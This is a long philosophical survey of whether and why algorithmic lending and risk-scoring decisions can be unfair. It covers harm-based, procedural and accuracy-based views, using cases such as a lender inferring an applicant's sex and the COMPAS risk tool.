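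Changing the baseline works for the German employee because he would have suffered further wrongs at home. Helen's applicants face no similar wrongs, so there is no later injustice to exclude from the comparison.

The remaining response distinguishes local harm, a setback in one respect, from global harm, which leaves someone worse off overall. This handles the first version of Helen's case, in which a place at Oxford makes up for the one lost at Cambridge, but not *Cambridge University 2* or *Capricious Teacher*, where the people who face prejudice lose no opportunity. Also, discrimination as usually defined always involves some disadvantage, so if any local disadvantage is enough to make an act wrong, all discrimination is wrong by definition. A harm theorist can avoid this by counting only certain local harms, such as humiliation.

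Ana may have suffered a less obvious local harm. In discussing paternalism, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions people's interest in keeping authority over matters that concern them. If Ana has an interest in deciding whether a lender may consider her sex, the lender set back that interest but more than made up for it with the loan. This is probably the best account of her complaint that a harm theorist can give. It requires that losing this control be bad for her even if she never learns of it and would have agreed if asked.

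It does seem possible to harm people without their knowing or minding. In an example from Slavny and Parr, Diane spends ten years on a philosophy book, then reads Nietzsche and stops caring about it. A colleague secretly destroys the manuscript just before another colleague can publish it. Arguably this harms Diane, although she never finds out and would not mind. A defender of the harm-based account could say that an affront to someone's dignity harms them in the same way. Slavny and Parr reply that if every bad attitude or insulting meaning counts as a harm, the account no longer differs from its rivals, since it relies on their explanations.

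Berndt (2018), in *Harm and Discrimination*, deliberately accepts a broader notion of harm, which compares how someone was treated with how they would otherwise have been treated, instead of comparing levels of well-being. A lender that secretly guesses Ana's sex could then harm her by treating her worse than a lender that asks, even if both approve her. But a defender of this view still has to explain why guessing is worse treatment than asking, and can't do so by appealing to Ana's well-being. Shu Ishida's proposal that discrimination frustrates a reasonable preference not to suffer it has a similar problem. If harm makes the preference reasonable, the explanation is circular, and if something else does, then that also explains the wrong without appealing to harm.

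### Bad character and harmless malice

A harm theorist can also accept that these cases are harmless and deny that anyone in them acts wrongly. On this view, we dislike what Helen does because she has a bad character, but she is allowed to do it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson supports this reply by separating an act's permissibility from the agent's intention and fault. Arneson (2006), in *What Is Wrongful Discrimination?*, illustrates the distinction with a man who gives his wife what he believes is poison but is actually the medicine she needs to survive. He is a would-be murderer, but giving her the medicine is the right thing to do.

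Slavny and Parr answer with another poisoning case. Two people want a third dead. One dose of the poison kills painfully, while two kill quickly. The first poisoner has already given a dose when the second adds another, intending to kill but sparing the victim a painful death. If intentions never affect permissibility, the second poisoner does nothing impermissible, which Slavny and Parr find very hard to believe.

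Arneson's 2006 article takes a middle position. On his view, one can judge the outward act alone or together with its motive, and whether the motive is part of "the act itself" is partly a question of words. He allows that a person can wrongfully discriminate against somebody while treating them better than he otherwise would, for example by repaying a debt promptly only because he is prejudiced and thinks people of the creditor's group are pushy. This does not simply contradict Arneson's later slogan, because he was working within a moral framework that he said he would not ultimately endorse.

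In his later work, Arneson imagines standing on a busy pavement and angrily sticking pins in a doll of the singer Justin Bieber, knowing that this will not harm him. He says this may be stupid but is hardly wrong. Bad intentions therefore do not seem to be enough to make an act wrong.

Parr agrees about the doll, but for a different reason. He holds that bad intentions can make discrimination wrong only if there is some probability that the act will affect its target, though the effect need not be harmful. Helen's scheme changes where her applicants study, whereas the pins do nothing to Bieber. The probability can be one the agent believes in, one the evidence supports, or one that actually exists. So on his view, sticking pins in the doll would be wrong if the person doing it believed in voodoo.

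Parr's account gets the cases right, but he admits that he relies heavily on intuition. If the intention makes the act wrong, it is not obvious why the act must also affect the person, even in a neutral or welcome way. Ana's case easily meets this condition, since the inference certainly affected her. The greater obstacle to applying Parr's account to her is that the lender bore her no ill will. This also limits the appeal to character, since engineers who never knew what their model had learned did not necessarily show any vice.

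### Discriminatory killing

In *Is Discrimination Harmful?*, Bengtson uses a killing to argue against the harm-based account. Gunner wants to kill someone and sees two people, one Black and one white. He shoots the Black person, whom he believes to be morally inferior because of their race. The victim dies instantly and painlessly, the killing harms nobody else, and nobody ever finds out. Bengtson takes the discrimination to add to the wrongness of the killing. A defender of the harm-based account must then explain how the discrimination made the victim worse off, although the victim no longer exists.

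The usual explanation of how death harms people is that it deprives them of the good life they would have had. Bengtson objects that Gunner would still have discriminated wrongly if the victim had been about to be killed by a truck anyway, or would have had a life not worth living. Comparing the death with the victim's past does not help if that past was already full of discrimination. A harm theorist could say instead that Gunner frustrated the victim's preference not to suffer discrimination. But that seems to require that people can be harmed after they die, which philosophers dispute, and the victim might have preferred to be killed.

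Anyone who thinks that ordinary murder harms its victim has to solve the puzzle about death, and a harm theorist about discrimination could use whatever solution works there. A comparison that Bengtson makes in passing is harder for the harm theorist to answer. Suppose Gunner had chosen between the two people by flipping a coin, and the victim had been the same. That person would have lost just as much, so if the racist choice is worse, the victim's loss of life does not explain why.

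### The welfare argument against fairness

Judgements about invented cases may seem a weak basis for rejecting the harm-based view. In *The Conflict between Notions of Fairness and the Pareto Principle* (1999), the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell instead consider how to choose laws and policies. They argue that anyone who gives fairness weight of its own must sometimes prefer a rule that makes everyone worse off.

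They define well-being broadly, to include anything people value, so if Ana dislikes secret profiling, that already counts. A notion of fairness, in their sense, is a principle for judging rules that depends at least partly on something other than well-being. Let x be a complete description of a situation and Uᵢ(x) the well-being of person i in it. A purely welfare-based judgement has the form

W(x) = F(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x))

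while a judgement that gives fairness its own weight has the form

Z(x) = F(U₁(x), …, Uₙ(x), x)

A non-welfarist assessment of a policy can count facts about the situation even if they make no difference to anybody's well-being. Under the Pareto principle, one policy is preferable to another if everyone is better off under it.

If everyone starts with the same income, preferences and risks, they will all favour the rule that gives each of them the best prospects. A notion of fairness that selects a different rule therefore selects one that is worse for everyone. Kaplow and Shavell show how to construct such a case by starting with a rule that is both fairer than its alternative and better for everyone, then raising its administrative costs until everyone would be slightly better off under the alternative. The first rule is still fairer, so someone who gives fairness independent weight will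 choose it if the difference in well-being is small enough.

Their numerical example compares two rules for car accidents. Under the negligence rule, drivers pay for damage only if they were at fault, and well-being is 100. Under strict liability, drivers pay for any damage they cause, even if they were not at fault, and well-being is 90. An analyst who thinks the negligence rule is fairer gives that fairness a weight of 5. If administrative costs reduce well-being under negligence to 88, everyone is better off by 2 under strict liability. But the analyst still chooses negligence, because 88 + 5 = 93 is more than 90.

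In lending, too, a rule requiring lenders to notify applicants before inferring their sex might cost so much that every borrower would prefer to do without it. Computer scientists have proved related results about particular fairness rules for algorithms. In Ana and Ben's case, if the inference were banned, Ana would lose her loan and the lender its profit, and Ben would still get nothing. The ban would therefore violate the stronger form of the Pareto principle, which favours a policy if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

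*The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (Chang 2000), however, identifies two assumptions that the argument needs besides the Pareto principle. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking, so a sufficiently small gain in welfare cannot outweigh a fixed advantage in fairness. Independence means the ranking of two options does not depend on which other options are available. Chang shows that dropping either assumption lets someone value fairness without violating the Pareto principle. Fairness could break ties between policies that are equally good for welfare, or people could have a right to the fairest option unless everyone prefers another.

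Kaplow and Shavell object that the waivable right lets even a tiny saving override any amount of unfairness. Chang replies that this happens only when everybody would agree to it, and that otherwise fairness takes priority. In a later exchange, Kaplow and Shavell (2004, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*) concede that extending their result across societies requires assumptions such as independence, but say that this is irrelevant to judging policies within a single society. Even in that case, their theorem assumes continuity in at least one good, so it does not apply to the tiebreaker.

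Other critics question what the result would show even if its assumptions held. Waldron (2003), in *Locating distribution*, attributes the conclusion that fairness should have no independent weight to an idiosyncratic definition of fairness. Taggart (2016), in *Fairness Versus Welfare*, argues that the result gives no independent reason to accept any part of welfare economics.

In Ana's case, the argument affects how much weight a pro tanto wrong can have. If the weight is fixed, like the analyst's 5 points, the wrong will sometimes justify denying everyone a small benefit. If the wrong is outweighed whenever everyone gains, it is compatible with the Pareto principle but would rarely stop a lender from doing what this one did. Either way, Kaplow and Shavell's argument is about which rule to adopt, and even the best available rule can leave some people with a justified complaint, perhaps one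 that calls for an explanation or an apology.

### What the view offers for algorithms

The harm-based account gives stronger grounds for objecting to real scoring systems than to Ana's lender, because real systems usually affect more people. One manager's prejudice may add almost nothing to a social pattern, but a lender that scores a million applicants with one model can change the pattern noticeably, so the worry that a single contribution makes no difference is much weaker. Scale can also count in a system's favour. If women in Ana's country have trouble getting credit, thousands of extra approvals may reduce a disadvantage that is especially important on Lippert-Rasmussen's account.

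A system can help a woman today and hurt her, or other women, later. Loan officers who see that the model rewards women for reliability might come to think of women as cautious and steer them away from larger business loans. The lender might store its guess about Ana's sex and later sell that record to an employer that avoids hiring women. Even before any sale, storing the guess puts her at risk, and some philosophers count a risk of disadvantage as a disadvantage in itself.

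Harm to third parties also matters on the harm-based account. If the lender had money for only one more loan, the points that helped Ana could deny another applicant that loan. Defenders of the account can object to the process for that reason, but they may then have to say that the lender wronged the other applicant instead of Ana. Slavny and Parr doubt that implications of this kind are plausible, and this one would leave Ana without a complaint of her own.

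Arneson has also suggested judging rules by their effects instead of judging each act. Discrimination is usually harmful, and people who decide case by case whether theirs is an exception will often get it wrong. A rule against all discrimination may therefore prevent more harm than one that permits the harmless cases. The same reasoning could support a ban on secretly inferring applicants' sex, even when the inference helps them. On this version, the lender acts wrongly by breaking a rule that protects people in general, so the objection to Ana's treatment depends on what similar inferences do to other people.

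Suppose that the lender deletes its guess as soon as it has calculated Ana's score. No employee sees the guess, no stereotype spreads, the lender has plenty of money, and Ben's result is unaffected. Someone who judges each act by its effects must say that nothing is left to object to. They can explain any remaining unease as a habit formed from cases in which secret profiling does hurt someone. That explanation is plausible, since hardly anyone has dealt with a lender whose secrecy is known to be harmless. But their view implies that if Ana found out and asked why nobody had consulted her, the lender could show her the two scores, 590 and 610, and would owe her no further answer.

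## The view that people are owed reasons, consideration and a say

Some philosophers would say that the lender owes Ana a better answer than two numbers. They think that an institution making an important decision about someone owes that person things such as a proper look at their case, an account of the reasons, or a chance to speak. An institution can fail everybody equally in these respects, so this kind of wrong need not involve discrimination. It can also be done to people who receive a favourable decision.

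### What fair legal procedures are for

Legal philosophers disagree about why courts should follow fair procedures. In *Why Care About Fair Legal Procedures?*, on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Alexis Morin-Martel contrasts Ronald Dworkin, who valued fair procedures for helping courts reach correct verdicts, with Denise Meyerson, who thinks they also matter in themselves.

On Dworkin's view, a court that convicts an innocent person does them a moral wrong in addition to taking away their freedom. The state should therefore spend a considerable but not unlimited amount to prevent mistakes. It must also spread the remaining risk fairly, so that its procedures don't leave some people more exposed to mistakes than others.

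This gives people a claim that does not depend on how their own case turns out. A woman with Ana's finances whose data looked like a man's would get no extra points, and the lender would refuse her. Ana ran that risk too, and because the lender never told her about the guess, she could not have corrected a wrong one. But her complaint is weak, because without the inference she would have had no chance of a loan, and a woman whom the system misread would have a much stronger one.

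Meyerson points to trials in which the evidence is so clear that nothing the defendant said could change the verdict. It still seems wrong to convict without letting the defendant take part. Someone who values procedure only for its results can reply that courts can't reliably tell when a hearing is pointless, or that our intuitions about these unusual cases come from ordinary ones, where hearings prevent mistakes.

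Meyerson therefore bases the value of the procedure itself on self-respect. Research by Tyler and others suggests that defendants care about fair treatment as well as the verdict, and that treatment they see as unfair damages their self-respect even when they win. On this relational theory, people take a court's treatment of them as their society's judgement of their standing, and they need self-respect to pursue any plan of life. But the evidence concerns procedures that seem unfair. Morin-Martel observes that it is less clear whether the theory can explain the value of procedures that really are fair when actual and perceived fairness differ. Ana never learns what the lender did, so whether its procedure was fair has no effect on how fair it seems to her. A private lender's score is also a much weaker statement of a person's standing in society than a criminal verdict.

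### Duties of consideration

A theory about what decision-makers must do, rather than how their subjects feel, avoids the problem of secrecy. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that people who make high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or parole, owe duties of consideration to those they decide about. These duties concern both what decision-makers believe and what they do. Automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate these duties, which counts heavily against using systems whose workings nobody can follow.

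A loan officer who read only the first page of an application would fail the applicant epistemically, and one who read all of it but decided by the applicant's surname would fail the applicant practically. An opaque system can put a conscientious officer in a similar position. She sees that Ana scored 610 but not which facts produced the score, so she can't tell whether the system missed something important. She also can't base an approval on Ana's circumstances, because she doesn't know which of them counted, only that people with such scores usually repay.

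These failures don't require contempt or any other bad motive, so the theory fits Ana's lender better than most accounts of discrimination do. It also applies as easily to approvals as to refusals. An obvious objection is that a reliable score may be all the consideration anyone needs. Doctors don't wrong their patients by prescribing drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. One possible reply is that making a credit decision, unlike prescribing a drug, means judging what a particular person can be trusted to do. Even then, the duty would restrict how the officer uses the score but not necessarily forbid using it. She could treat it as one piece of evidence and look at Ana's finances herself.

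### A right to an explanation

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced a model to rate its teachers and used the ratings to help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone who could explain why. Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral right to an explanation in cases like this, regardless of what the law requires. In her view, a right must protect an important and widespread interest that is under threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only tolerable burdens.

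She calls the interest here informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to present their interests to those who make the rules, plan their lives to meet those rules, and get mistakes corrected. This matters most in hierarchical institutions, including private ones, that people cannot realistically avoid.

People often need more than a bare piece of evidence to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs, and every employer turned him down after a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest rating. His father, a retired lawyer, saw grounds for a discrimination complaint, but most applicants don't have a parent with legal training. Vredenburgh concludes that institutions should explain their rules and why those rules are appropriate, and provide free expert help in using these explanations.

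The reasons people are owed need not explain every calculation. An Australian system for detecting welfare fraud treated yearly income as if it were earned evenly across the year, so it issued false debt notices to people with seasonal work. Once campaigners publicised the general method, people could challenge their notices without knowing how the system had processed their own files.

Ana has an interest in an explanation too, since she will reasonably assume that she qualified on her own record. If she later applies to a lender that uses the same threshold but does not infer anyone's sex, it will refuse her and she won't know why. However, Vredenburgh allows the duty to explain to vary with what is at stake, and her example of a strong duty in lending concerns adverse decisions. Ben's claim to an explanation is therefore stronger than Ana's.

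Other philosophers doubt that people have a general right to an explanation. In *No right to an explanation*, Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that no such right exists for most kinds of explanation in most cases. Cordasco and Véliz (2026) argue that an explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. When decision-makers, whether human experts or software, have to discover the right criteria as they go, these demands conflict with accuracy. Requiring detailed explanations would then make decisions worse, so they conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot justify a general right, though legality, fairness or trust may justify a right in particular cases.

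This is a serious problem for detailed explanations, but less serious for the general ones Vredenburgh asks for. Without simplifying its model, the lender could tell applicants that it infers their sex and adds points for women.

One can also doubt that transparency is the right goal. Some philosophers distinguish a transparent system, which reveals how it reached a decision, from a justifiable one, which helps people understand why the decision is correct. The hospital algorithm that used past costs to measure illness illustrates the difference. Researchers could see exactly what it predicted but still had to work out whether medical need was the right criterion and whether cost was a good guide to it. On this view, justifiability serves the usual aims of transparency (fair procedures, trust, planning and the ability to challenge decisions) at least as well. A second program could write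 the justification after an opaque model had made the decision, as long as its reasons were sound.

The proposal suits a patient choosing a treatment, who mainly needs to know whether the treatment is right for them. In Ana's case, it leaves out the disputed inference from her sex. The lender could show her, correctly and without mentioning her sex, that the loan is affordable and that she is likely to repay it. Anyone who thinks the inference wronged her will say that she has received a good argument for the loan but not the lender's reason for granting it.

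### When are two cases alike?

Procedural justice is often thought to require at least that a decision-maker treat like cases alike. In *Proceed with Caution*, Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2022) use this principle to argue for human deliberation. They hold that arbitrary decisions, including those of private lenders, are always pro tanto wrong, and that applying the same rules consistently protects people against such decisions.

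The principle leaves open which cases are alike, and Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that the answer depends partly on structural injustice, meaning institutions and practices that systematically disadvantage some social groups. Suppose a mortgage lender's model correctly assigns four applicants the same credit risk. One is a single mother whose career has gaps because she had no affordable childcare. Two are a couple in a neglected district where lenders once refused loans to Black residents. The fourth has had no comparable disadvantage. The model treats all four the same, but Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think the first three have a claim to different treatment.

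Structural injustice is a confounder: it affects both the model's input data and the risk the model predicts. As long as the injustice is stable, the predictions stay accurate, so checking their accuracy won't reveal that anything is missing. Removing race from the data can also hide the problem, since some proxies are hard to recognise. For instance, formerly redlined districts (those where lenders refused to lend) are hotter because they have more pavement and fewer trees, so average neighbourhood temperature can be a proxy for race even though it looks like ordinary weather data.

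More sophisticated methods still need someone to decide what counts as similar. One rule, from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, requires a model M to satisfy

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

for any two people x and y. Here d measures how different the people are for the purpose at hand, and D measures how different their chances of each outcome are. The rule enforces consistency once somebody has chosen d, but choosing it is a moral judgement. Nor can a designer simply add up separate disadvantages. Black women may have higher rates of paid employment than either white women or Black men and still face obstacles to credit that neither group does.

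Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach conclude that people must make these judgements. A loan officer commits what they call doxastic negligence if she decides what an applicant deserves purely from a model's output, without asking whether that output should settle the matter. She can be negligent even if her belief is correct. She should consider other options, such as different loan terms, ask whether a refusal would hurt one applicant more than another, and check her own biases. If she is unsure how far injustice has affected an applicant, she should give them the benefit of the doubt while she finds out more.

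Lending need not stop, because she can act while remaining ready to revise her decision. It is harder to say whether all of this is a matter of procedure. The four applicants are alike for the purpose of predicting repayment. The case for treating them differently seems to rest on who should bear the burdens of past injustice, which is a matter of distributive justice. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach partly anticipate this, since they allow that someone could accept their practical conclusions without deriving them all from procedural justice.

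### Can language models deliberate?

The argument also assumes that only humans can make the necessary moral judgements. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach state this in a footnote but make an exception for trustworthy artificial general intelligence that shares human values, which they considered a distant prospect. The systems they had in mind turn a set of inputs into a prediction. Current language models can also read an applicant's letter about her lack of childcare, request documents, compare her with another applicant, and set out the case for treating them differently. They can suggest a smaller loan or a later first payment, the kind of option that Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach thought predictive systems could not find.

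So the assumption no longer holds as a claim about who can produce the relevant reasoning, though it may still hold as a claim about whose reasoning a lender may rely on. The reasons a language model writes down do not always match the process that led to its answer, so an officer may read a thoughtful comparison of two applicants that had little influence on the recommendation. But people rationalise too, and an officer may often rely on a colleague's assessment without repeating all the work. To treat a model differently, one would have to show that its judgement is less reliable or harder to check than the colleague's.

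The lender, not the model, still has to answer for any mistake. This supports the narrower conclusion that someone or something must deliberate about whether the cases are alike, and that a person or organisation must be responsible for the result. Whether a human should review every application then depends largely on how well the model does the deliberating.

Ana's lender fails even this weaker test, because nobody asked whether her sex was a relevant difference between her and Ben. There may be good reasons to treat them differently, for example if her score is low because she took time off to look after children. But the lender did not add the points for any such reason, so if her sex was relevant, the lender treated her correctly by accident.

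### Procedure beyond the model

A model that compared people perfectly would still be only part of a procedure. In *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions*, Xiang and Raji (2019) object that machine-learning researchers have used "procedural fairness" to mean identifying the input features that lead to a model's output. They call this a "narrow and misguided view" of a legal idea. They argue that procedural justice concerns the whole system around an algorithm, including whether people can contest its decisions and whether those who run it have exercised due diligence. In law, procedural justice typically means hearings, reasons, appeals and officials who must answer for mistakes.

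Two lenders could use identical models but treat applicants differently. One might tell applicants what it has inferred about them, correct errors and let an independent reviewer overturn decisions, while the other does none of this. A test based only on the features a model uses would give both lenders the same result, although most people would much rather deal with the first. Later work has kept this narrower focus. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) draws on Leventhal's and Thibaut and Walker's theories but adapts them to the model's own decision-making process.

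The features matter too, since Ana objects partly to the lender's use of her sex. But if the lender had left her sex out, she would still have had no way to see or challenge what it used instead.

### A mathematical definition of equal say

Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, define fairness by who influences a decision, not by which features go into it. In a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, someone repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and must learn their average rewards by trying them. In the multi-agent version, each pull gives everyone in a group a reward, which may differ from person to person. A policy sets the probability of pulling each arm.

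With N agents, a policy is procedurally fair if one can divide its total probability into N equal shares and assign each agent's share entirely to the arm or arms that agent likes best. If yᵢₖ is the probability that agent i contributes to arm k, each agent's contributions add up to 1/N, yᵢₖ is zero unless k is one of agent i's favourites, and the probability of arm k is the sum of all agents' contributions to it.

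In the main example, two agents get a reward of 1 from arm 1 and nothing from arm 2, while a third gets the reverse. Different aims then lead to different policies. The last column shows how much of the total probability one can assign to the agents under the rule.

| Aim | Chance of arm 1 | Chance of arm 2 | Average reward, first two agents | Average reward, third agent | Procedural fairness score |
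|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal say | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 each | 1/3 | 1 |
| Equal rewards | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 each | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| Largest total reward | 1 | 0 | 1 each | 0 | 2/3 |

Caiata and colleagues prove that in some problems a perfectly procedurally fair policy cannot also make rewards perfectly equal, and that in some it cannot maximise total reward. These conflicts are often mild. Across 7,776 simulated problems, policies that gave everyone an equal say scored on average 0.98 out of 1 for equality and 0.97 for total reward. Policies with other aims scored lower on equal say, averaging between 0.67 and 0.87.

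Another of their examples bears more directly on whether a process can wrong someone who does well. One agent gets 1 from arm 1 and 0.99 from arm 2, while the other gets 0 and 1. A standard compromise, which maximises the product of their average rewards, always pulls arm 2. The first agent then does almost as well as possible but never gets their favourite. Giving both agents an equal say would mean pulling each arm half the time, which raises the first agent's average reward from 0.99 to 0.995 and cuts the second agent's from 1 to 0.5. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they give representation a value of its own. Many people in the first agent's position would probably rather give up their say.

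The definition also leaves out much of what having a say usually means. The algorithm estimates each agent's favourites from the rewards they receive, so nobody has to express a view, offer evidence or hear a reply. Xiang and Raji's criticism therefore applies here too. The definition suits a group choosing something it will share, such as which public projects to fund, but it is little help in deciding whether a lender should approve Ana, since other applicants have no claim to a vote on her loan.

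### Whether someone who got what they wanted can complain

Caiata and colleagues retell a story from the psychologists Lind and Tyler about a woman who went to court over a traffic ticket. The court dismissed her case, but she left angry because she thought she had strong evidence and the judge had never listened to it. Her complaint is understandable, but she may also have wanted vindication, which the dismissal did not give her. Unlike her, Ana had no argument ready that the lender refused to hear.

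The duty of consideration gives Ana a better case, since a decision-maker can neglect it and still reach the right answer. The duty also clearly matters when a lender says yes, because an unaffordable loan may harm someone more than a refusal. Ana's loan suited her, but if the lender approved it without checking that it would, the lender was careless with her interests, like a pharmacist who hands over the right pills without reading the prescription.

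But this carelessness would be just as objectionable if the model had ignored Ana's sex, so it does not explain what is wrong with the inference. To explain that, Ana has to argue that the lender should have told her about the inference and let her object. A notice on the application form and an option to refuse might be enough, without a hearing for every successful applicant. If Ana had read the notice and agreed, most of her complaint would disappear.

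Perhaps Ana would have agreed to let the lender guess her sex, but that doesn't excuse the lender if the choice was hers. A surgeon who operates on a patient without asking seems to wrong them even if the operation succeeds and they would have said yes. The comparison works only if Ana has some authority over what others infer about her, as patients do over their bodies. She can't forbid every inference, since a lender has to estimate whether she will repay. Anyone who thinks the lender wronged her must explain why it needed her permission to guess her sex but not to guess whether she would repay.

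## The view that fairness can require using protected attributes

One answer is that the lender needed no permission for either guess, because Ana's sex is simply more evidence about whether she will repay. On this view, relying on a protected attribute is not wrong in itself, and refusing to consider it can be unfair. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, make the statistical case. They use the term anti-classification for a rule against using protected attributes. If d(x) is the decision about a person with features x, the rule requires

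d(x) = d(x′)

whenever x and x′ differ only in protected attributes. They argue that this can harm the very groups its supporters want to protect.

Suppose women who start with 590 points repay as often as men who start with 610. Ana's 590 then understates how reliable she is, and adding 20 points corrects the error. Ben has no grievance, because at 595 he is a greater risk than she is. If the lender had ignored Ana's sex, it would have refused her while approving men who were no more likely to repay.

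### When the same score means different risks

The best-known evidence comes from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Corbett-Davies and Goel examined scores from Broward County, Florida, that did not account for sex. Fewer than half of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, and this two-point gap persisted across the scale. A judge who detained everyone with a 7 or above would detain women with a 7 while releasing men with a 6 who were more likely to reoffend.

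Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to apply one cut-off to everybody's actual risk. For example, if the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone, a judge should detain defendants who are at least 50% likely to reoffend. With the Broward figures, the judge would release a typical woman with a score of 7 and detain a typical man with the same score. A judge who took sex into account could detain fewer people and keep the public just as safe.

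They also point out that if sex added no information, a lender could train its model on men alone and then use it to score women. Most people would object that finances might relate to repayment differently for women, and that possibility is a reason to let the model take sex into account.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a moral version of the argument by the philosophers Lazar and Stone. They hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its designers could improve its predictions for that group without unreasonably worsening them for others. In their view, people who use such a model reinforce existing injustice, especially if past injustice caused the inaccuracy.

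COMPAS is better known for a dispute about race, which it does not use as an input. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,214 Broward defendants by ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high-risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of Black defendants low-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at similar rates in both groups.

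Both were right. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot meet both standards, as these invented figures show:

| | Group A (100 people) | Group B (100 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| High-risk label | 75, of whom 45 reoffend (60%) | 25, of whom 15 reoffend (60%) |
| Low-risk label | 25, of whom 5 reoffend (20%) | 75, of whom 15 reoffend (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

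Each label means the same thing in both groups, but harmless people in group A are about four times as likely as those in group B to get the high-risk label.

The argument for using sex relies on Northpointe's standard, that a given score should mean the same risk for everyone. Some philosophers don't think this is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 proposal by Babic and Johnson King, who think fairness requires caring equally about each group. For each group, they compare the number of people a tool wrongly labels high-risk with the number it wrongly labels low-risk, and they treat a difference in this ratio between groups as prima facie evidence of unfairness. In the table, the ratio is 6 to 1 for group A and 2 to 3 for group B. This test also requires knowing which group people belong to, but only to check the tool, not to score anyone.

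### State v. Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the accuracy argument in State v. Loomis (2016; republished by California Courts, 2024). The trial judge had refused Loomis probation, citing his risk scores, his record and the seriousness of his crime. Loomis argued that COMPAS, the tool that produced the scores, violated his right to due process by considering his sex. The court replied that a tool that ignores sex appears bound to misclassify both men and women, so considering sex serves "the interests of institutions and defendants".

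Because men reoffend more often than women, taking Loomis's sex into account would make him look more dangerous. He benefited only in the sense that defendants have an interest in courts having correct information, which makes his case closer to Ben's than to Ana's.

The ruling is also narrow. Loomis did not claim a violation of equal protection, the constitutional guarantee that usually governs distinctions by sex, and the court found that he had not shown that the judge relied on his sex. The court also did not determine how COMPAS used sex. Loomis contended that COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said that it gave men and women the same assessment and then compared each person with a reference group of their own sex.

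This difference matters for the accuracy argument because comparing a woman with other women shows whether she is riskier than most of them, not how likely she is to reoffend. If women reoffend less overall, the same rank would tend to mean a lower risk for a woman than for a man, so the method the state described might not solve the problem found in Broward.

Accuracy also depends on the records, and courts have records of arrests and convictions, not offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white Americans who commit the same offence often face different chances of arrest, particularly for minor crimes such as drug use. A model that used race to predict arrests could turn that difference in policing into a difference in estimated risk. Ana's lender may have a similar problem. If its loan officers used to approve only exceptionally reliable women, the women in its records would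 default less often than the men even if female applicants in general were no safer. The 20 points would then result from past discrimination against women.

### Fairness through awareness

Protected attributes can also matter because the same achievement means different things in different groups. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) introduced the similarity rule described earlier, which lets two people's chances differ only as much as the people differ for the task at hand. If two applicants differ by 0.1 and one has an 80% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 70% and 90%.

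Judging which people are similar may require knowing which group each belongs to. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority community that steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the rest of the population does the opposite. An organisation that looks for talent among people who studied economics could select equal proportions of both groups and still choose the wrong people from the minority, because it ignored their background.

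Dwork and colleagues distrust the firm that makes the decisions, so they are not arguing that firms may use protected attributes as they please. They want the measure of similarity to be public and open to revision, and they expect that a regulator would usually impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it.

In a footnote, Dwork and colleagues mention colleges that add points to disadvantaged applicants' SAT scores, which resembles what the lender does for Ana, though the reasons differ. A college may add points because a low score can hide ability that a student had no chance to develop. The lender adds them because of a pattern in its repayment records, and would subtract points from women if the pattern reversed. Dwork and colleagues' method could allow either adjustment, but not one the lender keeps secret.

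### Models that cannot see the attribute

Some designers try to make results more equal without letting a model use protected attributes in its decisions. They use people's sex during training to push the model towards similar approval rates for men and women, then withhold that information when the model assesses new applicants. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that such a model learns to rely on other features that distinguish women from men.

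Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, among whom women had 5 years' experience on average and men had 11. The employer had hired on experience alone, so it had hired many more men. The women also tended to have longer hair, which had never affected hiring. The researchers then trained a model to equalise hiring rates without access to applicants' sex, and it did so by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years' experience, whom the employer would previously have hired, and accepted some long-haired men who had too little experience to have been hired before.

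An employer that openly used sex could instead require less experience of women and hire the most experienced applicants from each group. No woman would then lose out to a less experienced woman. Lipton and colleagues prove that separate cut-offs like these are the most accurate way to achieve a given balance between the groups' hiring rates. To hire more women with the smallest loss of accuracy, an employer should add those who only just missed the original cut-off, but a model that uses hair length will often add others.

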